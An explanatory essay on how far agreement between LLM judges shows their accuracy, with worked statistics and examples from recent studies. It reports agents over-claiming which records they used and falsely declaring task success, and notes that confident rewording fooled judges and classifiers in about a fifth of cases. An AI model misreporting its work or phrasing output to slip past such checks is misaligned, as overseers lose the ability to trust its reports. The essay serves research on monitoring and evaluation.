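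Agreement varied more between questions in *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates New York City, where some agents try to reach a destination and others try to talk them into passing billboards. Three judges from different companies read the travellers' movements and written reasoning, then scored each traveller from 1 to 5 for goal-directedness (how efficiently it headed for its destination) and for susceptibility to manipulation. On 200 journeys that all three had scored, weighted kappas between pairs of judges were 0.62 to 0.76 for goal-directedness and 0.13 to 0.30 for susceptibility. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.648 for goal-directedness and 0.204 for susceptibility.

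The judges and the journeys were the same, so the gap must come from the question or from how the scores were distributed. Kappa could be low, for the reasons described above, if nearly every traveller got the same susceptibility score, but Sinha and colleagues don't report the distribution. Their explanation is that a harmless detour and a successful manipulation can look alike in a transcript. They use the susceptibility scores only to illustrate broad patterns and don't base strong claims on them. They don't need to, because the simulation records every traveller's position, and their main measure of susceptibility is whether a traveller reached a billboard.

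The question of whether an agent used a shared record, as in Khan's S-Bus experiment, is more like the question about manipulation than the question about goal-directedness. A judge can assess goal-directedness by following the agent's route step by step, but to assess manipulation or use of a record, it has to guess what the agent would have done without the advice or the record.

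## What can be concluded when the judges agree only moderately?

Two judges can reject the same share of an agent's claims and still disagree about which claims are false. In Khan's S-Bus experiment, an agent listed the shared records it had used at each step. LLM judges checked a sample of these lists and rejected 32% of the reported uses, and Khan gives a kappa of 0.46 between two of the judges. The kappa covers every pair of step and record in the sample, whereas the 32% covers only reported uses, so the two figures don't describe the same set of verdicts. They still provide realistic values for a hypothetical example in which two judges assess the same claims, each reject 32% of them, and have a kappa of 0.46.

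### Equal rates, different claims

By chance alone, these judges would agree on $0.32^2 + 0.68^2 = 56.5\%$ of the claims. A kappa of 0.46 raises this to $0.565 + 0.46 \times 0.435 = 76.5\%$, so they disagree on 23.5 claims in every 100. Since both reject 32, the disagreements must divide evenly between them. In round numbers:

| | Judge B rejects | Judge B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A rejects | 20 | 12 | 32 |
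| Judge A accepts | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Judges A and B reject the same number of claims, but not the same claims. Judge B accepts 12 of the 32 claims that judge A rejects, and rejects equally many that judge A accepts. If a paper reported only the two rejection rates, readers would not see this disagreement, and judge B would seem to confirm judge A's result.

Other studies have found agreement similar to that in S-Bus. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that assess agents' tool calls, pairs of judges who could see the correct answer agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the correct answer, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.559. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the rise to a prompt that compressed the verdicts into fewer values, rather than to real consensus. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 76% agreement between different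 judges, almost the same as in the table above, and 86% agreement when one judge repeated its own work.

Some conclusions follow from the table without any assumption about how the judges make mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that disagreement between two experts proves that they can't both be perfect, whereas complete agreement rules out nothing. Here, one judge or the other must be wrong about each of the 23.5 disputed claims in every 100, so at least one of them is wrong about 12 or more. The table doesn't rule out that both judges are wrong about all 76 claims on which they agree.

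### From agreement to accuracy

Drawing further conclusions requires an assumption, usually that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among the true claims, and separately among the false ones, a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely.

Let $T$ be 1 if a claim is an over-claim and 0 if it is true, and let $\theta$ be the share of claims that are over-claims. Let $A$ be 1 if the first judge rejects the claim and 0 if it accepts it, and define $B$ the same way for the second judge. A judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of over-claims it rejects, and its specificity $c$ is the share of true claims it accepts. Youden's index, $J = s + c - 1$, is the rate at which a judge rejects over-claims minus the rate at which it rejects true claims. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

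If errors are independent given the truth, the verdicts can vary together only because both depend on $T$. This gives

$$\text{Cov}(A,B) = J_A J_B\,\theta(1-\theta), \qquad \text{Cov}(A,T) = J_A\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

and the same for $B$ and $T$. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations turns it into a correlation, and the terms combine to

$$\text{corr}(A,B) = \text{corr}(A,T) \times \text{corr}(B,T).$$

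The correlation between the judges is the product of their correlations with the truth. When both judges reject the same share of claims, kappa equals this correlation. *Beyond kappa* notes that the version of kappa that assumes equal rates is a form of intraclass correlation.

In the example, the two judges' correlations with the truth multiply to 0.46. If the judges are equally accurate, each correlates with the truth at $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$, which is higher than their correlation with each other. But one judge could also be perfect while the other correlates with the truth at only 0.46. We can't tell from kappa which case holds or which judge is better.

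Nor does it determine the true over-claim rate. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why by counting. Two raters have two error rates each, which together with the true rate makes five unknowns, while a two-by-two table of verdicts contains only three independent numbers. Assuming equally accurate judges reduces the unknowns to three. But it also forces the two kinds of disagreement to be equal, which leaves only two independent numbers, the rejection rate $q$ and kappa. One unknown is always left over, so a whole family of solutions fits:

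$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,q(1-q)}{\theta(1-\theta)}}, \qquad s = q + (1-\theta)J, \qquad c = 1 - q + \theta J.$$

The only limit is that neither $s$ nor $c$ can exceed 1. For judges that do better than chance, this means

$$\frac{\kappa q}{\kappa q + 1 - q} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{q}{q + \kappa(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.32$ and $\kappa = 0.46$, the true rate can lie anywhere from about 18% to 51%. Letting the judges differ in accuracy doesn't widen this range. Each row below reproduces the table of verdicts:

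| True over-claim rate | Sensitivity of each judge | Specificity of each judge |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 49% | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 51% | 0.63 | 1.00 |

If the true rate of over-claiming is 32%, the judges miss some over-claims and wrongly reject an equal number of true claims, so the errors cancel in the total. If it is 49%, they almost never reject a true claim but miss more than a third of the over-claims. A human annotator also checked the agent's lists in Khan's experiment and rejected 49% of the reported uses, but the agreement between the judges doesn't show that the annotator was right and the LLM judges were too lenient, because it fits a true rate of 25% or 40% just as well.

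Higher agreement narrows the range, but kappa has to be very high before the range becomes small:

| Kappa, when both judges reject 32% | Possible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 18% to 51% |
| 0.60 | 22% to 44% |
| 0.80 | 27% to 37% |
| 0.90 | 30% to 34% |

These ranges ignore sampling error. With 400 claims, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.46 runs from about 0.36 to 0.56, and a kappa of 0.36 is compatible with true rates from 14% to 57%.

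Kappa falls when one label is rare. For the judges with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90, it would drop from 0.46 to below 0.2 if only 5% of claims were false. A researcher therefore can't use a kappa from one set of tasks to measure the same judges' accuracy on another. Thompson and Walter (1988) conclude that kappa can indicate validity only under certain circumstances, and advise estimating kappa on a population similar to the one where the measurement will be used.

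A third judge would help. With three judges there are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations of their verdicts give seven independent numbers from which to estimate them. Walter and Irwig applied this to three radiologists who independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Without knowing the correct diagnoses, they estimated from the verdicts that 5.4% of the men had the condition (standard error 2.3 percentage points) and that the three radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases.

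Another option is to have two judges assess two sets of claims with different over-claim rates. If each judge's error rates are the same in both sets, this gives six independent numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. The sets could come from easy and hard tasks, for example, although a judge may well make more mistakes on the hard ones. Both designs still assume that the judges' errors are independent, and judges that make the same mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

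### Correcting a judge's rate

A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can calculate the true over-claim rate from the judge's rejections. The rejected claims consist of over-claims that the judge caught and true claims that it wrongly rejected, so the rejection rate is $p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for LLM judges. In the example, where $p$ is 0.32, a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90 give a corrected rate of 32%, while 0.64 and 0.99 give 49%. The formula only converts error rates into a corrected rate, and those error rates can't be determined from the agreement between the judges.

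A judge's error rates have to be measured on cases where someone has established the right answer in another way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The correction can be large even for a judge this good. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of a set of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, because the model wrongly matches about 3% of dissimilar pairs. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes the error rates are the same across all the pairs.

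For claims about use, establishing the truth would take ablations, at least for a sample of claims.

A small sample of known cases makes the corrected rate very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with a rate of zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90 assesses 400 claims, and researchers estimate both figures from another 100 claims, 32 of them false. A corrected rate of 32% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44%.

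The correction also magnifies random error in the rejection rate by $1/J$, which is about 1.5 for the judge just described and 5 for a judge with a $J$ of 0.2. The correction fails if the judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an LLM judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. Where it did raise flags, the paper estimates that the true rate was three to six times higher, but treats this as an order of magnitude because the judge's sensitivity had been measured per pattern of failure, while its flags referred to single turns of a conversation. A low over-claim rate from a judge with low or unknown sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that an agent's reports are honest.

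### Recall measured against the reports

Over-claims also affect results scored against an agent's reports, as in S-Bus. One detection method there used GPT-4o to read the agent's output and recovered 59.3% of the reported uses. Over-claiming does not imply that the recall figures are upper bounds on the methods' recall of genuine use, although Khan argues that it does.

Let $\pi$ be the share of reports that are genuine and $r$ the share of all reports that a method recovers. If the method recovered as many false reports as possible, they would account for $1-\pi$ of the total, leaving at least $r - (1-\pi)$ for genuine ones. If it recovered as many genuine reports as possible, they would account for $r$ or $\pi$, whichever is smaller. The method's recall of genuine reported uses therefore lies between

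$$\frac{\max(0,\; r - (1-\pi))}{\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\min(r, \pi)}{\pi}.$$

In Khan's sample, $\pi$ is 0.681 according to the LLM judges and 0.514 according to the human annotator. Taking each value as correct in turn gives these limits for a keyword search and for three language models that Khan tested as detectors of use:

| Method | Recall against reports | Recall of genuine reported uses if π = 0.681 | The same if π = 0.514 |
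|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.073 | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.593 | 0.40 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.751 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.52 to 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.772 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |

The published recall falls inside the limits in every case. It would be an upper bound only if the method recovered false reports at least as often as genuine ones, but a method with any ability to recognise use should recover genuine reports more often. If GPT-4o recovered 70% of the genuine reports and 36% of the false ones, its recall against all reports would be 0.593 when $\pi$ is 0.681, and the published figure would understate its recall of genuine reports.

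Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect reference. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example with a test that detects 80% of real cases. The test's measured sensitivity is still 80% against a reference that misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive, if the two err independently. If they tend to detect the same patients, the measured sensitivity is 96%. Against a different reference that does give false positives, it is 51%. An over-claiming agent resembles this last reference, whose false positives make a good method look worse than it is.

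The effect on precision is easier to predict. Of the uses that GPT-4o returned, 91.6% were in the agent's reports. Removing false reports from the answer key can only lower this figure, and in the worst case allowed by a $\pi$ of 0.681 it would fall to 42%. But GPT-4o may also have returned genuine uses that the agent didn't report, and counting those would raise precision.

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas that correct for errors in an imperfect reference, but they require the reference's sensitivity and specificity. Here the reference is the agent's report, so a researcher would need to know how often the agent leaves out records it used. Khan mentions that agents may under-report but gives no rate. If agents left out many such records and the methods missed them too, the methods' recall of all genuine uses could be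 lower than the published figures. The over-claim rate is not evidence of this, because the lower recall would result from under-claiming.

Some comparisons between methods remain valid even when the judges agree only moderately. If one method recovers more reports than another by a margin larger than the over-claim share, it must recover more of the genuine ones, because false reports can't account for the whole difference. GPT-4o beats keyword search by 0.52, which exceeds both estimates of the over-claim share, 0.319 and 0.486. GPT-4o mini's lead of 0.18 over GPT-4o exceeds neither. GPT-4o mini may still be better at finding genuine uses, but its lead could also come from recovering more of the false reports.

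### Why a log can still cover nearly everything

S-Bus logs the records each agent fetches. Over a session, this log contained 99.8% of the records that agents reported using. Khan says over-claims inflate this figure and revises it to under 70%, which is about 99.8% multiplied by 68.1%, the share of reports that the LLM judges accepted.

The product, about 68%, is the share of reports that are both logged and genuine, not the share of genuine uses that the log covers. Of every 1,000 reports, 998 are in the log and 319 are false. To find the log's coverage of genuine reported uses, the false reports must be removed from both the total and the logged reports. That leaves 681 genuine reports, of which at most two can be missing from the log, so coverage is at least 99.7%. With the human annotator's figure of 51.4%, it is at least 99.6%.

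Khan measured over-claiming with a single agent and coverage with several agents at once, so the over-claim rate in the coverage experiment is unknown. But even if only one report in ten in that experiment were genuine, the log would cover at least 98% of the genuine ones.

Unreported uses are a more serious threat to the coverage figure. An agent might rely on a record it never fetched, for instance because another agent's message repeated the record's content, and then not report it. Comparing the log with the reports can't detect such a use, because it appears in neither. If 681 of every 1,000 reports are genuine, about 290 such uses per 1,000 reports would bring coverage down to 70%. That many may be unlikely, but checking requires looking for uses among the records that the agent did not report.

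### Whether agents over-claim, and which agents do it more

The conclusion that the agent over-claims is fairly robust. If every claim were true, two independent judges who each reject 32% would both reject about 10 claims in 100. In the example, both reject 20. Either some of the claims are false or the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, at least 18% of the claims are false. An exact figure such as 32% is less well supported.

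Judges can also rank agents correctly without measuring any agent's rate correctly. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two agents, the difference between their rejection rates is $J$ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true difference. With a $J$ of 0.68, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7 points, in the same direction apart from sampling error.

A judge can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose that 32% of agent X's claims and 40% of agent Y's are false, but agent Y writes more persuasively. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90 for agent X, and 0.64 and 0.99 for agent Y, it would reject 32% of agent X's claims but only 26% of agent Y's.

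Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both were much worse at marking its answers. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the confidence intervals were about 100 points wide. A method that relies more on human labels correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

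Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't rule one out. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in $J$ could well have been zero for both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie.

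Agreement among judges about a ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), a study of agents that collaborate with incomplete information, three judges put seven test conditions in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of the three is used. They agreed on the order even though, on one of the two healthcare datasets, the scores that pairs of judges gave to the same item differed by 0.125 to 0.135 on average. But Fiedler's two judges also agreed on which model was better at biology, and both were wrong. To trust a ranking of agents by over-claiming, a researcher needs evidence that the judge treats every agent's reports alike, or a gap between agents too large to be explained by plausible differences in the judge's error rates.

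### Verdicts on single claims

A developer may want to use a judge to decide whether to believe a particular report. What matters then is the probability that a claim is false given that the judge rejected it. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)}.$$

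In the example, the probability that a rejected claim is false is 0.78 if the actual over-claim rate is 32% and 0.98 if it is 49%. If the rate is 18%, the lower end of the possible range, the probability is only 0.56, so nearly half of the rejected claims would be true. Among the claims that one judge accepts, 10% are false if the actual rate is 32%, and 26% if it is 49%.

Combining the two judges' verdicts helps with some claims much more than with others. The table shows what share of the claims in each group would be false, again assuming independent errors:

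| True over-claim rate | Both judges reject (20 claims) | Judges disagree (24 claims) | Both judges accept (56 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 32% | 96% | 47% | 3% |
| 49% | 100% | 96% | 11% |
| 51% | 100% | 100% | 12% |

When the judges disagree, their verdicts don't show whether a claim is true, because the same pattern of agreement is compatible with all 24 disputed claims being true and with all of them being false. These claims are also the main reason the range of possible over-claim rates is so wide. A researcher with a limited budget for ablations would learn most about the rate by testing some of them.

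Claims that both judges reject look much safer to act on, since at least 88% of them are false at every possible true rate. That figure depends on the judges' errors being independent. If a report mentions a record in passing and both judges miss the same sign that the agent relied on it, the second rejection is no further evidence that the claim is false.

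## Can judges agree with one another and still be wrong?

Judges agree more often when they make the same mistakes, so a high agreement score can come from shared errors as well as from accuracy. Suppose two judges label 100 claims, half of them false. Each judge labels 80 claims correctly, and its 20 errors are split evenly between true and false claims. If the errors are independent, both judges are right about 64 claims and both are wrong about 4, so they agree on 68. Chance agreement is 50%, which makes kappa 0.36. If the judges share half of their errors, kappa rises to 0.60, and if they share all of them, it reaches 1.

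| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 64 | 4 | 68% | 0.36 | 6% |
| Half | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Each judge is 80% accurate in every row. But a researcher who assumed that the judges were equally accurate and made independent errors would infer accuracies of 80%, 89% and 100% from the three kappas. As the judges agree more often, the verdicts they agree on also become less likely to be correct.

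### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for models that failed the same legal question.

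These percentages don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. That frequency matters for judges choosing between two labels, because two judges that are both wrong must give the same label. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both how often models fail together and whether they give the same wrong answer. It compares two models' agreement on all questions with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

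Both studies found that this overlap distorts judging. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama's answers were more accurate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a preference linked to the judge's model family in all four families it tested. Reports of use could be misjudged in a similar way. If an agent lists a style guide because style guides usually matter, a judge with the same expectation will probably accept the claim.

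Newer studies measure shared errors among judges directly. They score each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and then correlate the scores of each pair of judges. In the opening example, this correlation would be 0, 0.375 and 1. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to judges from seven model families that decided whether one sentence followed from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data.

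| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| SynthAVE: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three strongest judges in the table had the most similar errors. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two independent judges who were each wrong on about 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 0.6%. Multiplying that by 7.7 gives about 5%, so more than half of each judge's errors were shared.

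Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, including those 29, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. However, a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that a minority of the annotators also gave.

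Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was lower across model families (0.34) than within a family (0.53). But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models on the same task, with correlations of 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

### Missing evidence

Judges can share an error because none of them can see the fact that would settle the question. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it completed a task but the final state of the database shows that it didn't. In tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. They falsely reported success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but in only 3%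 on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani doesn't claim that the independent check caused the difference, because only one domain had such a check.

In AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps by writing code, agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs for which they gave an explicit status. This figure excludes two agent designs whose status was uninformative because they recorded "success" every time they finished.

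Advani gave transcripts from tau2-bench to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 across five prompts and a further test that supplied the full task specification.

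Simple text classifiers did much better. Advani trained them on labelled runs to recognise words and short phrases that tend to accompany false success, and they reached about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen. Reviewing the 10% of runs that one classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. All five judges were much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

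The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Removing the closing message gave the best result, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640. Judges that respond to the same phrases tend to accept the same false reports, so their agreement partly reflects how persuasively the agent writes.

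Advani argues that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, since the task specification didn't help them. But a specification describes what the database should contain at the end, not what it actually contained. The classifiers' success also doesn't prove that the transcript is enough to determine whether the agent succeeded. The classifiers had learned from hundreds of labelled examples which wording goes with failure on these particular tasks, and the judges hadn't had that training.

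In the AppWorld comparison, the gap between the best judge (0.54) and a classifier (0.95) is weaker evidence against judges than it appears. Every run had failed, and the two groups differed only in whether the agent reported success or admitted failure. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed its task, would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The classifier instead used the sequence of commands to predict which failures the agent would report as successes. Advani also found that judges took long sequences of commands as a sign of completion. That would be a weakness, but this comparison can't show how often it leads a judge to accept a false success.

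The classifiers transferred well to agents from model families they hadn't been trained on, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 on tau2-bench. They transferred less well between domains. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70, little better than the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Agents could also learn to evade the classifiers. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges. For reports of use, the training labels would have to come from ablations.

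### The wrong question

Judges can also agree on an accurate answer to a question that the researcher didn't mean to ask. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in Rodrigues's earlier work. Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some trials, each agent also received everything the other two wrote. GPT-4o mini compared the agents' messages with six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that contradicted them. The average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without the teammates' messages to 0.554 with them. Rodrigues originally concluded that the wrong destination had spread from the booking agent to its teammates.

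The teammates were mostly pointing out the error. For example, if the planner says that the booking agent has a different city from the one in the task, it mentions a wrong destination without accepting it. The original judge's instructions made no exception for such messages. Rodrigues therefore had three models from different companies read 1,832 saved messages and label each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. The table shows how much sharing messages changed the score, depending on what the judges counted.

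| What counts as an error | Effect of sharing messages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any incompatible statement, original judge | +0.265 | 0.225 to 0.305 |
| Any mention of a wrong value, new judges | +0.200 | 0.152 to 0.247 |
| A wrong value that the agent asserts as its own, new judges | −0.021 | −0.046 to +0.004 |

The planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the messages in the trials with sharing. By majority vote, the new judges found that 49 of them attributed the wrong destination to someone else and that none asserted it.

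Agreement between the judges did not show which question was the right one. Fleiss' kappa among the new judges was 0.763 when they were asked whether a message asserted a wrong value and 0.775 when they were asked whether it mentioned one. If Rodrigues had asked them only about mentions, they would have confirmed the false conclusion with slightly higher agreement.

The error in the original result is better established than the corrected result. No person has yet checked the new labels, although Rodrigues has set aside 120 messages for that check. In November 2026, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials with sharing and 40 without, using Claude models as judges. Sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 when two judges both had to find an assertion, and raised it by 0.016 when either one was enough. Both changes are much smaller than the original 0.265, so the original claim remains unsupported,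 but a small amount of spreading is still possible.

A rubric for checking whether an agent used a record could fail in the same way. If it asks whether the agent's output "reflects" the record, several judges may all say yes even when the agent discusses the record but rejects it, which is the mistake a keyword search makes.

### Ambiguous categories

A label can have more than one reasonable reading, and a judge may consistently apply the wrong one. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested memory systems that have to distinguish current facts about a user from outdated ones. Their judge, a Claude Sonnet model, classified each answer as correct, partial, wrong or an abstention. To check its labels, they had six models from five families label 100 of the same answers. The six agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa = 0.834). The median kappa was 0.814 between two of these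 models, but 0.715 between one of them and the original judge.

Most of the difference came from the label "partial". The panel's majority kept the original judge's label for 74 of the 76 answers marked correct, wrong or an abstention, but changed it for 19 of the 24 marked partial, 13 to correct and six to abstention. The rubric reserved "partial" for answers that mixed in outdated or wrong information, and Mullick and Tüzün found no such information in any of the 19. The original judge had used the label for answers that were merely incomplete.

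They then had another model re-judge all 748 partial verdicts across six systems. The share of correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points for every system, and the ranking didn't change. Their own system's lead over Mem0, a widely used competitor, fell from 12.6 to 11.0 points. The size of the correction is uncertain because this model changed only 11 of the 24 partial verdicts that the panel had also examined.

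The panel was probably right here, because the rubric's wording supports the panel's reading. But no person has checked the verdicts, and agreement alone wouldn't show that the six models understood a label as the researchers intended. "Used" is at least as ambiguous as "partial". One judge may apply it to any document the agent consulted, and another only to a document that changed the result. If every judge takes the first reading, they will agree with one another and still accept many over-claims.

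### What judges do well

Judges match people closely when the label is clear and they can see the evidence. In the CI-Work study of disclosure, the judge agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, deciding whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents came from the experiments the papers named. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same instructions and evidence as the human annotators. On 129 claims, it accepted 97% of those the annotators could trace to the right result, and 89% of the claims it accepted were traceable.

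The judge did worse with real numbers that were misplaced, such as a baseline model's result reported as the new method's. In the full set of labelled claims, it accepted 19 of 47 such numbers. On whether a claim was traceable, its kappa with the human labels was 0.64, compared with 0.96 between two annotators on a smaller sample. It was good at recognising supported claims but much less reliable at catching misplaced numbers. An over-claim of use resembles a misplaced number, because the item exists and looks relevant but didn't do what the report implies.

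Disagreement between judges is often more informative than agreement, because it can point to a fault in the rubric. The panel in *Fortunate Recall* lowered confidence in the original judge and traced the problem to a single label, which the researchers could then examine. In Rodrigues's study, each new judge had a kappa of 0.65 to 0.72 with the original judge on mentions of wrong values, but only 0.36 to 0.41 on assertions. A drop that large suggests that the original judge had been applying a different criterion. To find such faults, researchers have to compare judges label by label and read some of the disputed cases.

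### When another judge helps

Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. In the first column below, all errors are independent. In the second, one item in ten misleads every judge, and each judge also errs independently on a ninth of the remaining items.

| Number of judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, some shared errors |
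|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

When the judges share errors, adding more of them cannot raise the accuracy of the majority vote above 90%. The extra judges correct scattered mistakes, but they still agree on the wrong verdict for items that mislead all of them.

Real panels sometimes do worse than their best member, because weaker judges that share an error can outvote the best one. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On two of Kohli's three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and on the third they tied. Giving more weight to accurate judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. However, the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members, so a panel with an effective number of 2.6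 can still do better than a single judge. A researcher needs some items with known answers to find out whether a panel or a single judge is better.

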